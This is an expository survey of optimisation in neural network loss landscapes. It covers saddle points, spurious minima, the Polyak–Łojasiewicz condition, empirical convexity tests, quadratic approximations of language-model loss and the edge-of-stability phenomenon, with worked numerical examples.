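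Frye and colleagues ran 100 searches for critical points on a small network that reproduces digit images of 4 by 4 pixels. Only 14% ended near a likely critical point. Another 28% ended in gradient-flat regions, and the rest ended in neither. They then took the most gradient-flat point from each search, and these points showed the same rise of negative curvature with loss that Dauphin and colleagues had reported. The likely critical points didn't show this rise, and all had the same loss as a network whose parameters are all zero. Dauphin and colleagues didn't report how small a gradient they required, so their points may not have been critical points, and their curve is weak support for the counting argument.

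There is also a structural reason to doubt that the signs are random. Böttcher and Wheeler give a formula for the Hessian of a squared-error loss. For a network with one output f and correct answers y, it is

H = average of [∇f ∇fᵀ − (y − f) ∇²f],

where the average runs over the training examples, ∇f is the gradient of the output and ∇²f is the matrix of its second derivatives. The first term cannot give negative curvature, because along any direction δ it contributes (∇f·δ)², which is never negative. All negative curvature comes from the second term, which is multiplied by the network's errors. If the network fits every example exactly, the second term vanishes and no curvature is negative. The counting argument gives such a point a probability of practically zero, but here it is certain.

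For squared error, the formula explains why low points tend to have less negative curvature, without appealing to chance. It also explains why so many curvatures are near zero. A network with 13,002 parameters and ten outputs that fits 100 images exactly has at most 1,000 positive curvatures and at least 12,002 that are zero. Its minima are connected sets with many level directions, so the picture of a pit with walls on every side is wrong even at the bottom. But the formula doesn't rule out a poor minimum, where the errors are large and the curvatures are still all positive or zero.

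### Theorems for and against bad minima

For some networks, mathematicians can rule out bad local minima without assuming randomness. Kawaguchi studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation function. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their loss is not convex in the weights. He proved that for squared error, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle, whatever the network's depth and width.

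The two-parameter model with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² is the smallest example. If the product w₁w₂ is not 1 and either weight is non-zero, changing the other weight can move the product towards 1 and lower the loss. The only critical points are therefore the minima, where the product is 1, and the origin, which is a saddle. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) generalises this by showing that every local minimum of a deep linear network corresponds to one of a shallow network. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result from squared error to any convex differentiable loss, provided that the hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input layer or all at least as wide as the output layer. It also shows that bad minima can appear if the loss has corners.

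Kawaguchi extends his theorem to ReLU networks by assuming that each path switches on at random, independently of the inputs and weights. With this assumption, the network's average output equals that of a linear network, so the theorem applies to that average. In a real ReLU network, the inputs and weights determine which units are on, and the conclusion can fail without the assumption.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found spurious minima (local minima with higher loss than the global minimum) in a very simple case. A "student" network learns to match a "teacher" network of the same form on random Gaussian inputs. The teacher adds up the outputs of k ReLU units whose weight vectors are at right angles to each other. The student can reach zero loss by copying the teacher, but the loss has spurious minima for every k from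 6 to 20.

They found these minima by running gradient descent. When a run stopped at a loss well above zero, they checked that the gradient was tiny and that the smallest curvature λ was clearly positive. They then bounded the third derivatives along any direction by a constant B. If the gradient's length is at most ε, moving a distance t in any direction changes the loss by at least

−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

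For a suitable small t, this is positive in every direction, so the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere than at its centre. There must then be a local minimum inside the sphere. Because rounding errors could invalidate the proof, a computer checked the conditions with guaranteed precision.

Gradient descent often got stuck in these minima, and more often as k grew. When the student had one more unit than the teacher, far fewer runs got stuck, and with two or more extra units none did, in tests with up to 20 units. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) partly explains this by proving that, for several infinite families of symmetric spurious minima, adding one or two units turns the minima into saddles, which have a downhill direction that the smaller network lacked.

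Extra units don't remove every bad minimum, and you can build some by hand in much larger networks. One way is to copy the best linear classifier for some data into a deep ReLU network, with biases so large that every unit is on for every training example. A small change to the parameters leaves all the units on, so the network still computes a linear function and cannot beat the best linear one. The network is therefore at a local minimum, although other parameter settings may fit the data perfectly. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), Goldblum, Geiping and colleagues proved that suboptimal minima are widespread in realistic networks and used their theory to find examples. Frye and colleagues cite a similar proof for almost all networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data.

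A bad minimum matters in practice only if training reaches it. The usual random starting weights are small and have mixed signs, so about half the units are off for any given example, unlike in the hand-built network. But Safran and Shamir's student networks started from standard random weights and often got stuck. These networks had no spare units, whereas networks used in practice usually have some. Frye and colleagues note that ReLU networks can get stuck if all the units in one layer are off, but that careful initialisation prevents this.

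This evidence suggests that computation is better used on a somewhat wider network with sensible starting weights than on many random restarts of a network that is only just large enough. The clean comparison comes from networks with at most 20 hidden units, so the exact number of extra units needed is a poor guide to larger models. The general trend agrees with Choromanska and colleagues' experiments.

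### How gradient descent leaves a saddle

Even if most critical points with high loss are saddles, training need not stop at them. Each step multiplies the displacement from a saddle along a direction with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. This factor is above 1 when λ is negative, so the parameters move away from the saddle along its downward directions.

Gradient descent fails to leave a saddle point only if it has no displacement along any downward direction. In the two-parameter model, gradient descent from a nearby point on the line w₂ = −w₁ stays on that line and converges to the saddle at the origin. But a line has no area, so a random start lands on it with probability zero. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proves a general result for strict saddles, which have at least one direction of negative curvature. If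 the learning rate is below 1 divided by the largest curvature anywhere on the surface, gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to one.

Lee and colleagues' theorem covers only strict saddles, which have a direction of negative curvature. On the curve x³, the slope and curvature are both zero at x = 0. Gradient descent from any small positive x creeps towards that point and never passes it, even though the curve is lower on the other side. Kawaguchi proved that linear networks with three or more layers of weights have saddles without negative curvature, so the theorem doesn't cover them. It doesn't directly cover ReLU networks either, because their gradients can jump.

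Training that eventually escapes saddles may still take a long time to do so, though a single strict saddle causes only a modest delay. With η = 0.1 and a downward curvature of −1, a displacement of one millionth takes about 145 steps to grow to 1. Starting a thousand times closer to the saddle adds only about 72 steps, because the growth is exponential.

Several saddles in a row can slow gradient descent much more than a single one. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Jin and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function on which the number of steps grows exponentially with the dimension, even from ordinary random starts. Suppose each saddle has a different exit direction, and the surface curves upwards along that direction until the parameters reach that saddle. While the parameters are near the first saddle, gradient descent shrinks their displacement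 along the second exit direction, so they reach the second saddle very close to its centre and take longer to leave. If upward curvatures are twice as strong as downward ones, the time spent at each saddle is about twice the total spent at all the earlier ones. If the first saddle takes 1 unit of time, the next four take 2, 6, 18 and 54, and the total after 20 saddles is more than a billion units.

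Small random nudges break this chain. Jin, Ge and colleagues add one whenever the gradient becomes small (*How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, 2017). The nudge moves the parameters slightly along the escape direction, so earlier waits no longer lengthen later ones. On smooth functions, the number of steps needed to reach a point with a small gradient and no strongly negative curvature then grows only as a power of the logarithm of the dimension. Random batches give the parameters similar nudges at every step, though not equally in all directions. Du and colleagues' result therefore applies to gradient descent without noise on specially built surfaces, and it doesn't show that networks contain such chains.

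Saddle points are a bigger problem for second-order methods such as Newton's method, which divides the gradient along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the curvature in that direction. Near a saddle, the curvature is negative along the downward directions, so dividing by it reverses the step and takes the parameters straight to the saddle. Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing by the absolute value of the curvature instead. Steps along the downward directions then lead away from the saddle and are large even where the curvature is weak.

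### Plateaus and learning in stages

Saddles that don't stop training can still shape its course. Dauphin and colleagues describe earlier work on deep linear networks in which the error stayed high for a long time, fell abruptly, and then levelled off again. Two copies of the two-parameter model are enough to produce this pattern. Let one pair of weights learn the product 3 and the other the product 1, with the loss

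L = ½(a₁b₁ − 3)² + ½(a₂b₂ − 1)².

If all four weights start at 0.001 and η = 0.1, gradient descent gives these values:

| Step | a₁b₁ (target 3) | a₂b₂ (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 4.89 |
| 28 | 1.52 | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| 32 | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 3.00 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 70 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The run starts close to a saddle at the origin, where the negative curvatures are −3 and −1. The first pair of weights grows by 30% per step and the second by 10%, so the first pair converges while the second is still close to zero. This takes the parameters near another saddle, where the loss is 0.5 and one negative curvature remains. They leave it once the second pair has grown large enough to reduce the loss noticeably. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning. During each plateau, a pair of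 weights grows exponentially from a small value, and the loss hardly changes until those weights become large. If all the weights start ten times closer to zero, the first drop comes about 9 steps later and the second about 24 steps later.

Greater depth can make escape from a saddle point much slower. For a chain of three weights with the loss ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², every curvature at the origin is zero, but the loss still falls when all three weights increase together. If they start at 0.001, the gradient on each weight is only about a millionth, since it contains the product of the other two. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the weights take about 10,000 steps to reach a size that a two-weight chain with the same start and target reaches in about 70. Larger starting weights avoid most of this delay.

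Symmetry between hidden units can also produce a plateau. If two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same gradient and stay identical. Dauphin and colleagues describe a 1995 analysis in which a student network spent the first phase of training near such a state, with all its hidden units computing similar functions. Small differences between the units then grew along directions of negative curvature until each unit learned a separate part of the teacher's function. Random starting weights supply these differences, and larger differences shorten the plateau.

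### When the loss is flat but the gradient is not

The loss can stop falling even when the parameters are not near a saddle point or a minimum. For example, successive steps can land at the same height on opposite sides of a steep valley. The loss curve is then flat because it records only the height at each step, not the slope.

The simplest case has one parameter and the loss 10x², whose curvature is 20. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1. Starting from x = 0.5, the parameter jumps to −0.5, back to 0.5, and so on. The loss stays at 2.5 forever, while the gradient alternates between 10 and −10. No saddle point or local minimum is in the way. Halving the learning rate would take the parameter to the bottom in one step.

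This ambiguity affects the most practical evidence from Dauphin and colleagues. They trained a network with seven hidden layers to reproduce digit images, using SGD until the error stalled at 1.0. They then switched to their saddle-free method, and the error fell to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69. They took this as a sign that SGD had been stuck near a saddle. However, their method takes smaller steps in steep directions and larger ones in gentle directions, so it would also speed up progress along a steep-sided valley without a saddle.

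The gradient's size helps to tell these cases apart. Frye and colleagues estimated from the published plots that the gradient's length was still about 1 where the saddle-free run ended, only about ten times smaller than earlier in training. That is hard to reconcile with a run that has settled at a critical point. A gradient-flat region, where the slope stays nearly constant in the direction of the gradient, would fit better. Measuring the gradient over the whole training set therefore helps to explain why a loss has stalled. A single batch is not enough, since it can have a large gradient even where the full gradient is zero. If the full gradient is large, the parameters are not at a minimum or a saddle, and a lower learning rate is an easy thing to try first.

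## How far a bowl-shaped approximation predicts training

Training can avoid pits and escape saddle points on a surface that looks nothing like a bowl, so the bowl picture needs evidence of its own. It combines three claims that can be true or false separately:

- The loss is convex, so the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For a smooth loss, this means that no curvature is negative anywhere.
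- The loss is nearly quadratic around the current parameters, so the quadratic approximation stays accurate over the distance that the next stretch of training covers.
- Training behaves as it would on a convex function, so the loss keeps falling towards its lowest value at a predictable rate.

The function x⁴ is convex, but no quadratic approximates it well around its minimum, where the curvature is zero. The saddle xy is quadratic but not convex. The two-parameter model, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², isn't convex either, yet gradient descent from most starting points approaches a minimum at a steady rate, much as it would in a bowl.

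### Why the loss is not convex, even near its solutions

Fitting n examples exactly, with one output each, means solving n equations. A network is overparameterised if it has more parameters than equations, and its solutions then typically form connected sets, like the hyperbola in the two-parameter model. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows that the loss of such a network is generally non-convex in every region around a solution, however small.

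If two points are both at the lowest level of a convex function, so is every point on the straight line between them. The solutions in a convex region must therefore form a flat set, such as a piece of a line or a plane. But a network's outputs depend nonlinearly on its parameters, so the set usually bends. In the two-parameter model, the loss is zero at (1.1, 1/1.1) and at (1/1.1, 1.1), but about 0.00004 halfway between them. This rise shrinks as the two points move together, but stays above zero as long as they are distinct. Networks with fewer parameters than equations typically have isolated minima, and the loss is convex close to each one.

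A network's loss has no negative curvature where the network fits every example exactly, but negative curvature can begin right next to those solutions, so the loss may not be convex even in a small region around them. In the two-weight model, the curvatures are 2.03 and −0.01 where w₁ = w₂ and w₁w₂ = 1.01, just beyond the hyperbola of minima. *Fit without fear* (2021) concludes that any analysis of overparameterised networks must start from something other than convexity, even close to a minimum.

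### Fast convergence without convexity

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is the usual replacement. If L* is the lowest possible loss, the condition requires that for some positive constant μ,

½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μ(L(w) − L*).

Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, the gradient can be small only where little loss remains. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, trace the condition to two 1963 papers, one by Boris Polyak and one by Stanisław Łojasiewicz.

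Under the PL condition, gradient descent converges even if the loss isn't convex, provided that no curvature exceeds β and the learning rate is 1/β. The slope alone would lower the loss by ‖∇L‖²/β at each step, and upward curvature cancels at most half of that, so the loss falls by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2β). By the PL condition, this is at least μ/β times the remaining loss. If μ/β is 0.01, each step removes at least 1% of the remaining loss, and about 460 steps are enough to remove 99% of it. A convex bowl whose smallest curvature is μ has the same guarantee.

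The match with convex functions is incomplete. Momentum can greatly speed up gradient descent on a stretched bowl, but Karimi and colleagues point out that the PL condition alone doesn't guarantee this speed-up. The constant μ can also be so small that the condition's convergence guarantee has no practical value.

In the two-parameter model, ½‖∇L‖² equals (w₁² + w₂²) times the loss, so the condition holds with μ = 1 wherever w₁² + w₂² is at least 1. It fails at the origin, where the gradient is zero but the loss is ½. The condition fails at every critical point that is not a global minimum. Networks have saddle points, so it cannot hold over their whole loss surface.

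Liu and colleagues therefore ask for the condition only in a region around the starting point, with zero as the lowest loss. For squared error, they show that μ depends on the tangent kernel K, a table with one entry for each pair of training examples. The entry is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output on the two examples. If e is the list of the network's errors, then

‖∇L‖² = eᵀKe ≥ λ_min‖e‖² = 2λ_min L,

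where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K. The condition holds with μ = λ_min, provided that λ_min stays above zero throughout the region. It is zero if no small change to the parameters can reduce some particular combination of errors. There is always such a combination when the parameters are fewer than the equations. When there are many more parameters than equations, the points where this happens usually form a set with far fewer dimensions than the whole space.

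If the condition holds in a ball around the starting point with radius proportional to 1/μ, the ball contains a solution with zero loss, and gradient descent and SGD both converge to a solution at an exponential rate. Liu and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide networks meet the condition. If the output layer is linear, the tangent kernel changes by only about 1/√width within the ball, so if its smallest eigenvalue starts well above zero, it stays there.

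This result covers networks far wider than the data require. Large language models have billions of parameters, but fitting their training data may mean satisfying a comparable number of equations, so an exact fit may not exist. Liu and colleagues suggest that for such models the condition might hold only until the loss falls to some threshold, which would still explain progress up to that point.

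A few spare units may not be enough to make the PL condition hold. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies shallow ReLU networks that learn to match a smaller network of the same kind, and proves that the condition fails near every global minimum where the loss is differentiable. In Safran and Shamir's experiments on this kind of problem, extra units made gradient descent succeed more often, so training can go well without the condition.

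*From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) describes checking the condition in an actual run by computing ‖∇L‖²/(2(L − L_final)) at each point and seeing whether it stays above a positive constant. The final training loss, L_final, stands in for the lowest loss in the region. However, the denominator approaches zero at the end of the run even if the condition fails, so a high ratio there is weak evidence that it holds.

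### Convexity and smoothness along real training paths

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, tested the inequalities that convergence proofs rely on. They trained an 18-layer network on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, and they also trained two language models, BERT and GPT-2. For each task they used both AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and SGD with momentum.

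To measure convexity on a small scale, they compared successive points x_(t−1) and x_t on the training path, using the same batch f for both:

convexity gap = f(x_t) − f(x_(t−1)) − ∇f(x_t)·(x_t − x_(t−1)).

This is never positive on a convex function. On a quadratic, it equals minus half the curvature along the step times the squared length of the step.

For a larger scale, they took the end point x* of an earlier training run and computed

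convexity ratio = Σ ∇F(x_t)·(x_t − x*) / Σ (F(x_t) − F(x*)),

where F is the loss over a large batch or the whole training set. On a convex function, the ratio is at least 1. A ratio K between 0 and 1 still lets the standard proof go through, with a bound that is 1/K times worse. If the ratio is negative, the proof fails.

The update correlation is the dot product of the latest step and the gradient at the point where the step lands, with the gradient computed on a fresh batch. Standard proofs for smooth non-convex functions imply that it should be negative on average, meaning the loss surface still slopes down there in the direction of the step.

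| Task | Average convexity gap | Convexity ratio | Average update correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Negative, as on a convex function | Consistent with convexity for AdamW, above 0.5 for SGD | Positive |
| ImageNet | Positive | Not consistent with convexity | Positive |
| BERT | Changed sign during training | Between 0.1 and 1 | Positive |
| GPT-2 | Negative | Negative | Negative, but positive after shuffling or changing the data |

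The distance over which convexity is tested matters. In GPT-2, the loss surface curved upwards along the training steps, but the gradients did not have the relationship to a distant solution that convexity requires. Similarly, Yunis found that the loss between two possible SGD updates from the same point always looked convex, although the Hessian had a small amount of negative curvature throughout training.

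A negative convexity ratio rules out a convex loss, but training can still converge quickly. The earlier run's end point may not be where the measured run was heading, and even with the right end point, the downhill direction can point away from it for a while. Karimi and colleagues give an example of this, the "toilet flush" function, on which gradient descent still converges at an exponential rate because the PL condition holds.

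Tran and colleagues also tested smoothness, which in optimisation theory means that the gradient changes by at most a fixed constant times the distance moved. They divided the change in the gradient over each step by the length of the step. This ratio stayed bounded, but in many cases it was between 1,000 and 1,000,000, which makes the theoretical guarantees very weak. It also rose when the learning rate fell. A single constant chosen before training therefore describes the curvature during training poorly.

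The positive update correlations undermine the proofs more than they undermine the bowl picture. In a bowl with curvature λ, a step from x = 1 with a learning rate of 1.5/λ lands at x = −0.5, on the other side of the minimum. The loss falls by three quarters, but the gradient at the new point would send the parameter back the way it came, so the correlation is positive. Tran and colleagues suggest that training bounces between the walls of a narrow ravine, which would give the same sign. The positive correlations contradict the assumption that steps are short enough to stop before the surface starts to rise again.

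Another approach needs neither convexity nor smoothness. If each step is multiplied by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected change in loss equals the expected dot product of the new gradient and the unscaled step. In GPT-2 training, the running totals of the loss change and the dot product stayed close.

### Training a language model on an approximate loss

A loss that isn't convex might still be nearly quadratic over a useful distance. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing a language model's loss with approximations and training on those. The model had 150 million parameters, not counting the layers that convert tokens (words or pieces of words) to and from vectors, and it trained on 3 billion tokens of web text.

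They saved a checkpoint after each tenth of training. From each one, they trained for another tenth of the token budget on an approximation built at that checkpoint, with the same optimiser (Adam), optimiser state and learning-rate schedule as in the original run. They then put the resulting parameters into the real network and measured its loss on held-out text.

One approximation linearises the model. It replaces the network's outputs f by

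f_lin(θ) = f(θ_ref) + J(θ − θ_ref),

where θ_ref is the checkpoint and J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. It keeps the usual loss for language models, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Cross-entropy is convex in the outputs. Because the linearised outputs change in proportion to the parameters, the loss becomes convex in the parameters too.

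The other approximation goes further and makes the loss itself quadratic:

L_quad(θ) = L(θ_ref) + g·δ + ½ δᵀGδ, with δ = θ − θ_ref.

Here g is the gradient and G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the Hessian of the linearised model's loss. The full Hessian is

H = G + Σ (slope of the loss with respect to output k) × (second derivatives of output k).

This has the same form as Böttcher and Wheeler's formula for squared error. In both, only the second term can give negative curvature, here because cross-entropy is convex in the outputs. The quadratic is therefore convex by construction, so even if it predicts training well, it cannot show that the real loss is convex.

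The table shows how long each approximation predicted the fall in loss since the checkpoint to within 10%, as a percentage of the whole training budget. Each test covered a tenth of training, so the highest possible value is 10%.

| Sequences per batch | Approximation | From 10% of training | From 30% | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearised | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
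| 1 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linearised | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearised | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

Early in training, both approximations failed almost immediately. The linearised model keeps the exact cross-entropy, so its failure must come from the network's outputs changing nonlinearly with the parameters. In the middle of training, the linearised model predicted further ahead than the quadratic, so some of the quadratic's error there must come from replacing cross-entropy with a parabola. By the last tenth of training, both worked for most or all of the test.

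The approximation's late success may be due to smaller training steps rather than a more bowl-like surface. The learning rate followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. It was above half its peak at the 50% checkpoint but only about an eighth of it at the 90% checkpoint. Smaller steps keep the parameters closer to the checkpoint, and any smooth surface looks quadratic over a short enough distance.

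Two other results from Meterez and colleagues fit this explanation. The approximations tracked training very poorly when the learning rate stayed constant, even late in the run. Meterez and colleagues suspect a link to the edge of stability, where curvature stays near the largest value at which training is stable for a given learning rate. The distribution of curvatures also changed little between the middle and the end of training, although the predictive windows grew several-fold. Theory based on quadratics therefore describes the end of a run with a decaying learning rate better than its first half. The experiment used only one model size and one optimiser, so the exact windows may differ for other models.

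### Why the full quadratic approximation diverges

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a quadratic approximation of the loss using the full Hessian instead of the Gauss–Newton matrix. Training on this approximation diverged regardless of the learning rate, while training on the real loss remained stable.

The quadratic approximation diverges because of negative curvature, which makes the displacement from its stationary point grow at every step, as it does near a saddle. Lowering the learning rate η only delays the divergence. If the largest positive curvature is λ, the most negative is −λ/10, and η is 2/λ, the largest value that avoids divergence on a bowl with sharpness λ, then the displacement along the most negatively curved direction grows by 20% per step, or about 9,000-fold in 50 steps. With half that learning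 rate, it still grows about 117-fold.

Cai and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so they rescaled the curvatures to match. After the learning rate's warmup, the most negative curvature was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one. They call this the "edge of convexity" because the surface is close to convex but has enough negative curvature to ruin the quadratic approximation.

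The two results are compatible because they use different quadratic approximations. Meterez and colleagues dropped the part of the Hessian that contains all the negative curvature, while Cai and colleagues kept it. The length of the test doesn't explain the difference, because a tenth of Meterez and colleagues' training run at 1,024 sequences per batch is about 290 steps, which is more than enough for the growth in the example above.

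The two-parameter model shows how leaving out a real feature of the surface can improve the forecast. Start where w₁ = w₂ and w₁w₂ = 1.01, then raise one weight by t and lower the other by t. The three versions of the loss are:

- real loss: ½(0.01 − t²)²
- full quadratic: 0.00005 − 0.01t²
- Gauss–Newton quadratic: 0.00005

The real loss curves downwards at first, reaches zero at t = 0.1 and then rises. The full quadratic keeps falling without limit, to negative losses that the real network can't have, and gradient descent follows it. The Gauss–Newton quadratic is flat in this direction, so gradient descent on it misses a tiny improvement but doesn't diverge along it. The Gauss–Newton curvature across the hyperbola is 2.02, close to the real value of 2.03.

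Cai and colleagues instead removed the divergence by adding a penalty on the distance from the checkpoint. The penalty raises every curvature by the size of the most negative one, so training on the adjusted quadratic stays bounded if the learning rate is low enough. This is a weaker test than the one Meterez and colleagues used, because a bounded run can still predict the wrong loss.

The two teams disagree about the size of the negative curvatures. Meterez and colleagues also measured the full Hessian after Adam's rescaling, and found that the most negative curvatures were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at 64 sequences per batch and much larger at 1,024. The directions of negative curvature lay almost entirely in one type of layer. The team suspects that some neurons there almost never switch on, so their gradients are close to zero, and dividing by these tiny values inflates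 the curvature.

Differences in method might explain part of this disagreement. A single batch tends to exaggerate the most negative curvature, and Cai and colleagues found that the directions of that curvature were nearly perpendicular between batches. To average out the features of individual batches, they repeatedly multiplied a vector by curvature matrices from fresh batches. They estimated the most negative curvature by adding a constant to every curvature and finding the smallest constant that stopped the vector from growing. They also left out text with rare tokens, which can inflate curvature in the same way as inactive neurons.

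Their searches started from Adam's running average of recent gradients, which is close to zero for the weights of inactive neurons, and each lasted only 50 to 100 steps. The searches could therefore have missed the directions that Meterez and colleagues found. The full quadratic diverges whichever estimate is more accurate, because any negative curvature is enough to make it diverge.

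## Rolling downhill and training at the edge of stability

A ball that rolls downhill slowly enough never goes up, and its route depends only on the terrain. Applied to training, this picture assumes that each step is short compared with the distance over which the slope changes, that the loss falls at every step, and that the learning rate doesn't affect how steep the surface is along the route. A smaller learning rate would then only make training slower. Gradient descent does behave this way when its steps are very small, following a smooth curve called gradient flow, but it usually doesn't at the learning rates people use.

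### The limit on a parabola

On a parabola with curvature S, each step multiplies the displacement x from the minimum by 1 − ηS. The displacement shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so S must be below 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20:

| Curvature | Each step multiplies x by | Distance after 50 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | practically 0 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
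| 20 | −1 | 1 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 117 |

With a learning rate η of 0.1, gradient descent stops resembling a ball rolling downhill once the curvature exceeds 10, because every step then jumps across the minimum. The jumps get shorter and the loss falls until the curvature reaches 20, above which the jumps get longer. On a quadratic surface with many parameters, a curvature above 2/η in a single direction is enough to make gradient descent diverge.

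Momentum changes the limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) shows that the limit is (2 + 2β)/η for the heavy-ball version in Goh's article, or 38 when η = 0.1 and β = 0.9. For Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient slightly further along the direction of motion, the limit is (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)), or about 13.6 with the same settings.

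### Sharpness rises to the limit and stays there

Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness throughout full-batch training. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with η = 0.01, so the limit was 200. The sharpness rose until it reached 200. The parameters then began to jump back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, a little further each time, as they would on a parabola. After about 215 steps, the jumps were large enough to make the loss spike. The run would have diverged on a parabola, but here the sharpness hovered around 200 and the loss kept falling over long stretches, though it often rose from one step to the next.

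They call this regime the edge of stability and the rise in sharpness before it progressive sharpening. They found both in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with various activation functions, each trained with squared error and with cross-entropy. Both also appeared in networks with batch normalisation, in deep linear networks, and in a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on Wikipedia text. When they trained with momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the shifted limits.

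The learning rate determines where the sharpness stops rising. In one run, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate η from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and leveled off near 300. The sharpness of the surface that training passes over therefore depends on the learning rate, contrary to the rolling-ball picture.

A small enough learning rate avoids the edge, but training can then be very slow. For a VGG network, a standard photograph classifier, the sharpness along the gradient-flow path rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. Keeping the sharpness below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, which puts the limit at 12.5, training took 329 steps.

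Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening. Cohen and colleagues found less of it in wider and shallower networks and on easier tasks. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually fell at the end of training because its curvature shrinks as the network's predictions become confident.

Before training reaches the edge, the rolling-ball picture often works well. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with ten versions of SGD, with and without momentum, at learning rates from one ten-millionth upwards. Heavy-ball momentum with β = 0.9 effectively multiplies the learning rate by ten, because each gradient contributes ten times its size in total. After they multiplied each learning rate by the corresponding factor, the optimisers' loss and sharpness curves almost coincided until each optimiser reached its own edge. Training also followed gradient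 flow closely up to the edge in many of Cohen and colleagues' networks, though not in the transformer or the deep linear network.

At the lowest learning rates, Lee and Lee's runs ended with a lower sharpness than they started with, so sharpness doesn't rise in every run. But every run had 200,000 steps, so those with the lowest rates progressed the least. They may have stopped during the early dip in sharpness that the runs with higher rates also went through.

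### Why the curvature approaches 2/η

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a step has length d, and r is a suitably weighted average of the curvature along it, then for gradient descent on any smooth surface

change in loss = −½d²(2/η − r).

The loss falls if r is below 2/η and rises if r is above it. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, adds this up over a whole run. If each step counts in proportion to its squared length, then

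average r = 2/η − 2 × (total fall in loss) / (sum of squared step lengths).

Suppose η = 0.01, the loss falls by 2, and the squared step lengths add up to 1. The average curvature along the steps is then 200 − 4 = 196. In a run that rolls smoothly, the squared lengths add up to only about η times the fall in loss, so the two terms nearly cancel and the average stays far below the limit of 2/η. If the parameters keep jumping back and forth, the sum of squared lengths keeps growing while the total fall in loss stays bounded, so the average must approach 2/η.

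This holds from any starting point, but only if the steps don't shrink to zero and the loss doesn't diverge. It doesn't explain why the jumps stay bounded.

### How the jumps limit themselves

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found an explanation in the cubic term, which the quadratic approximation drops. A valley whose walls get steeper along its length shows how it works. Let x be the distance from the valley floor and s the position along it, with the loss

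L(x, s) = ½sx² − ½s.

The first term is a parabola across the valley with curvature s, so moving to a larger s means moving to steeper walls. The second term makes the floor slope down in that direction, which produces progressive sharpening. This surface has no lowest point, so it can stand only for a small region of a real one. With η = 0.1, gradient descent gives

new x = (1 − 0.1s)x,
new s = s + 0.05(1 − x²).

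The second line contains x², which is the same on both walls. A large jump therefore pushes s down whichever side it lands on. Starting from x = 0.1 and s = 20, exactly at the limit, the run goes as follows:

| Step | Distance from the valley floor | Curvature across the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 21.0 |
| 33 | 1.12 | 21.4 |
| 43 | 2.89 | 19.7 |
| 51 | 0.99 | 18.1 |

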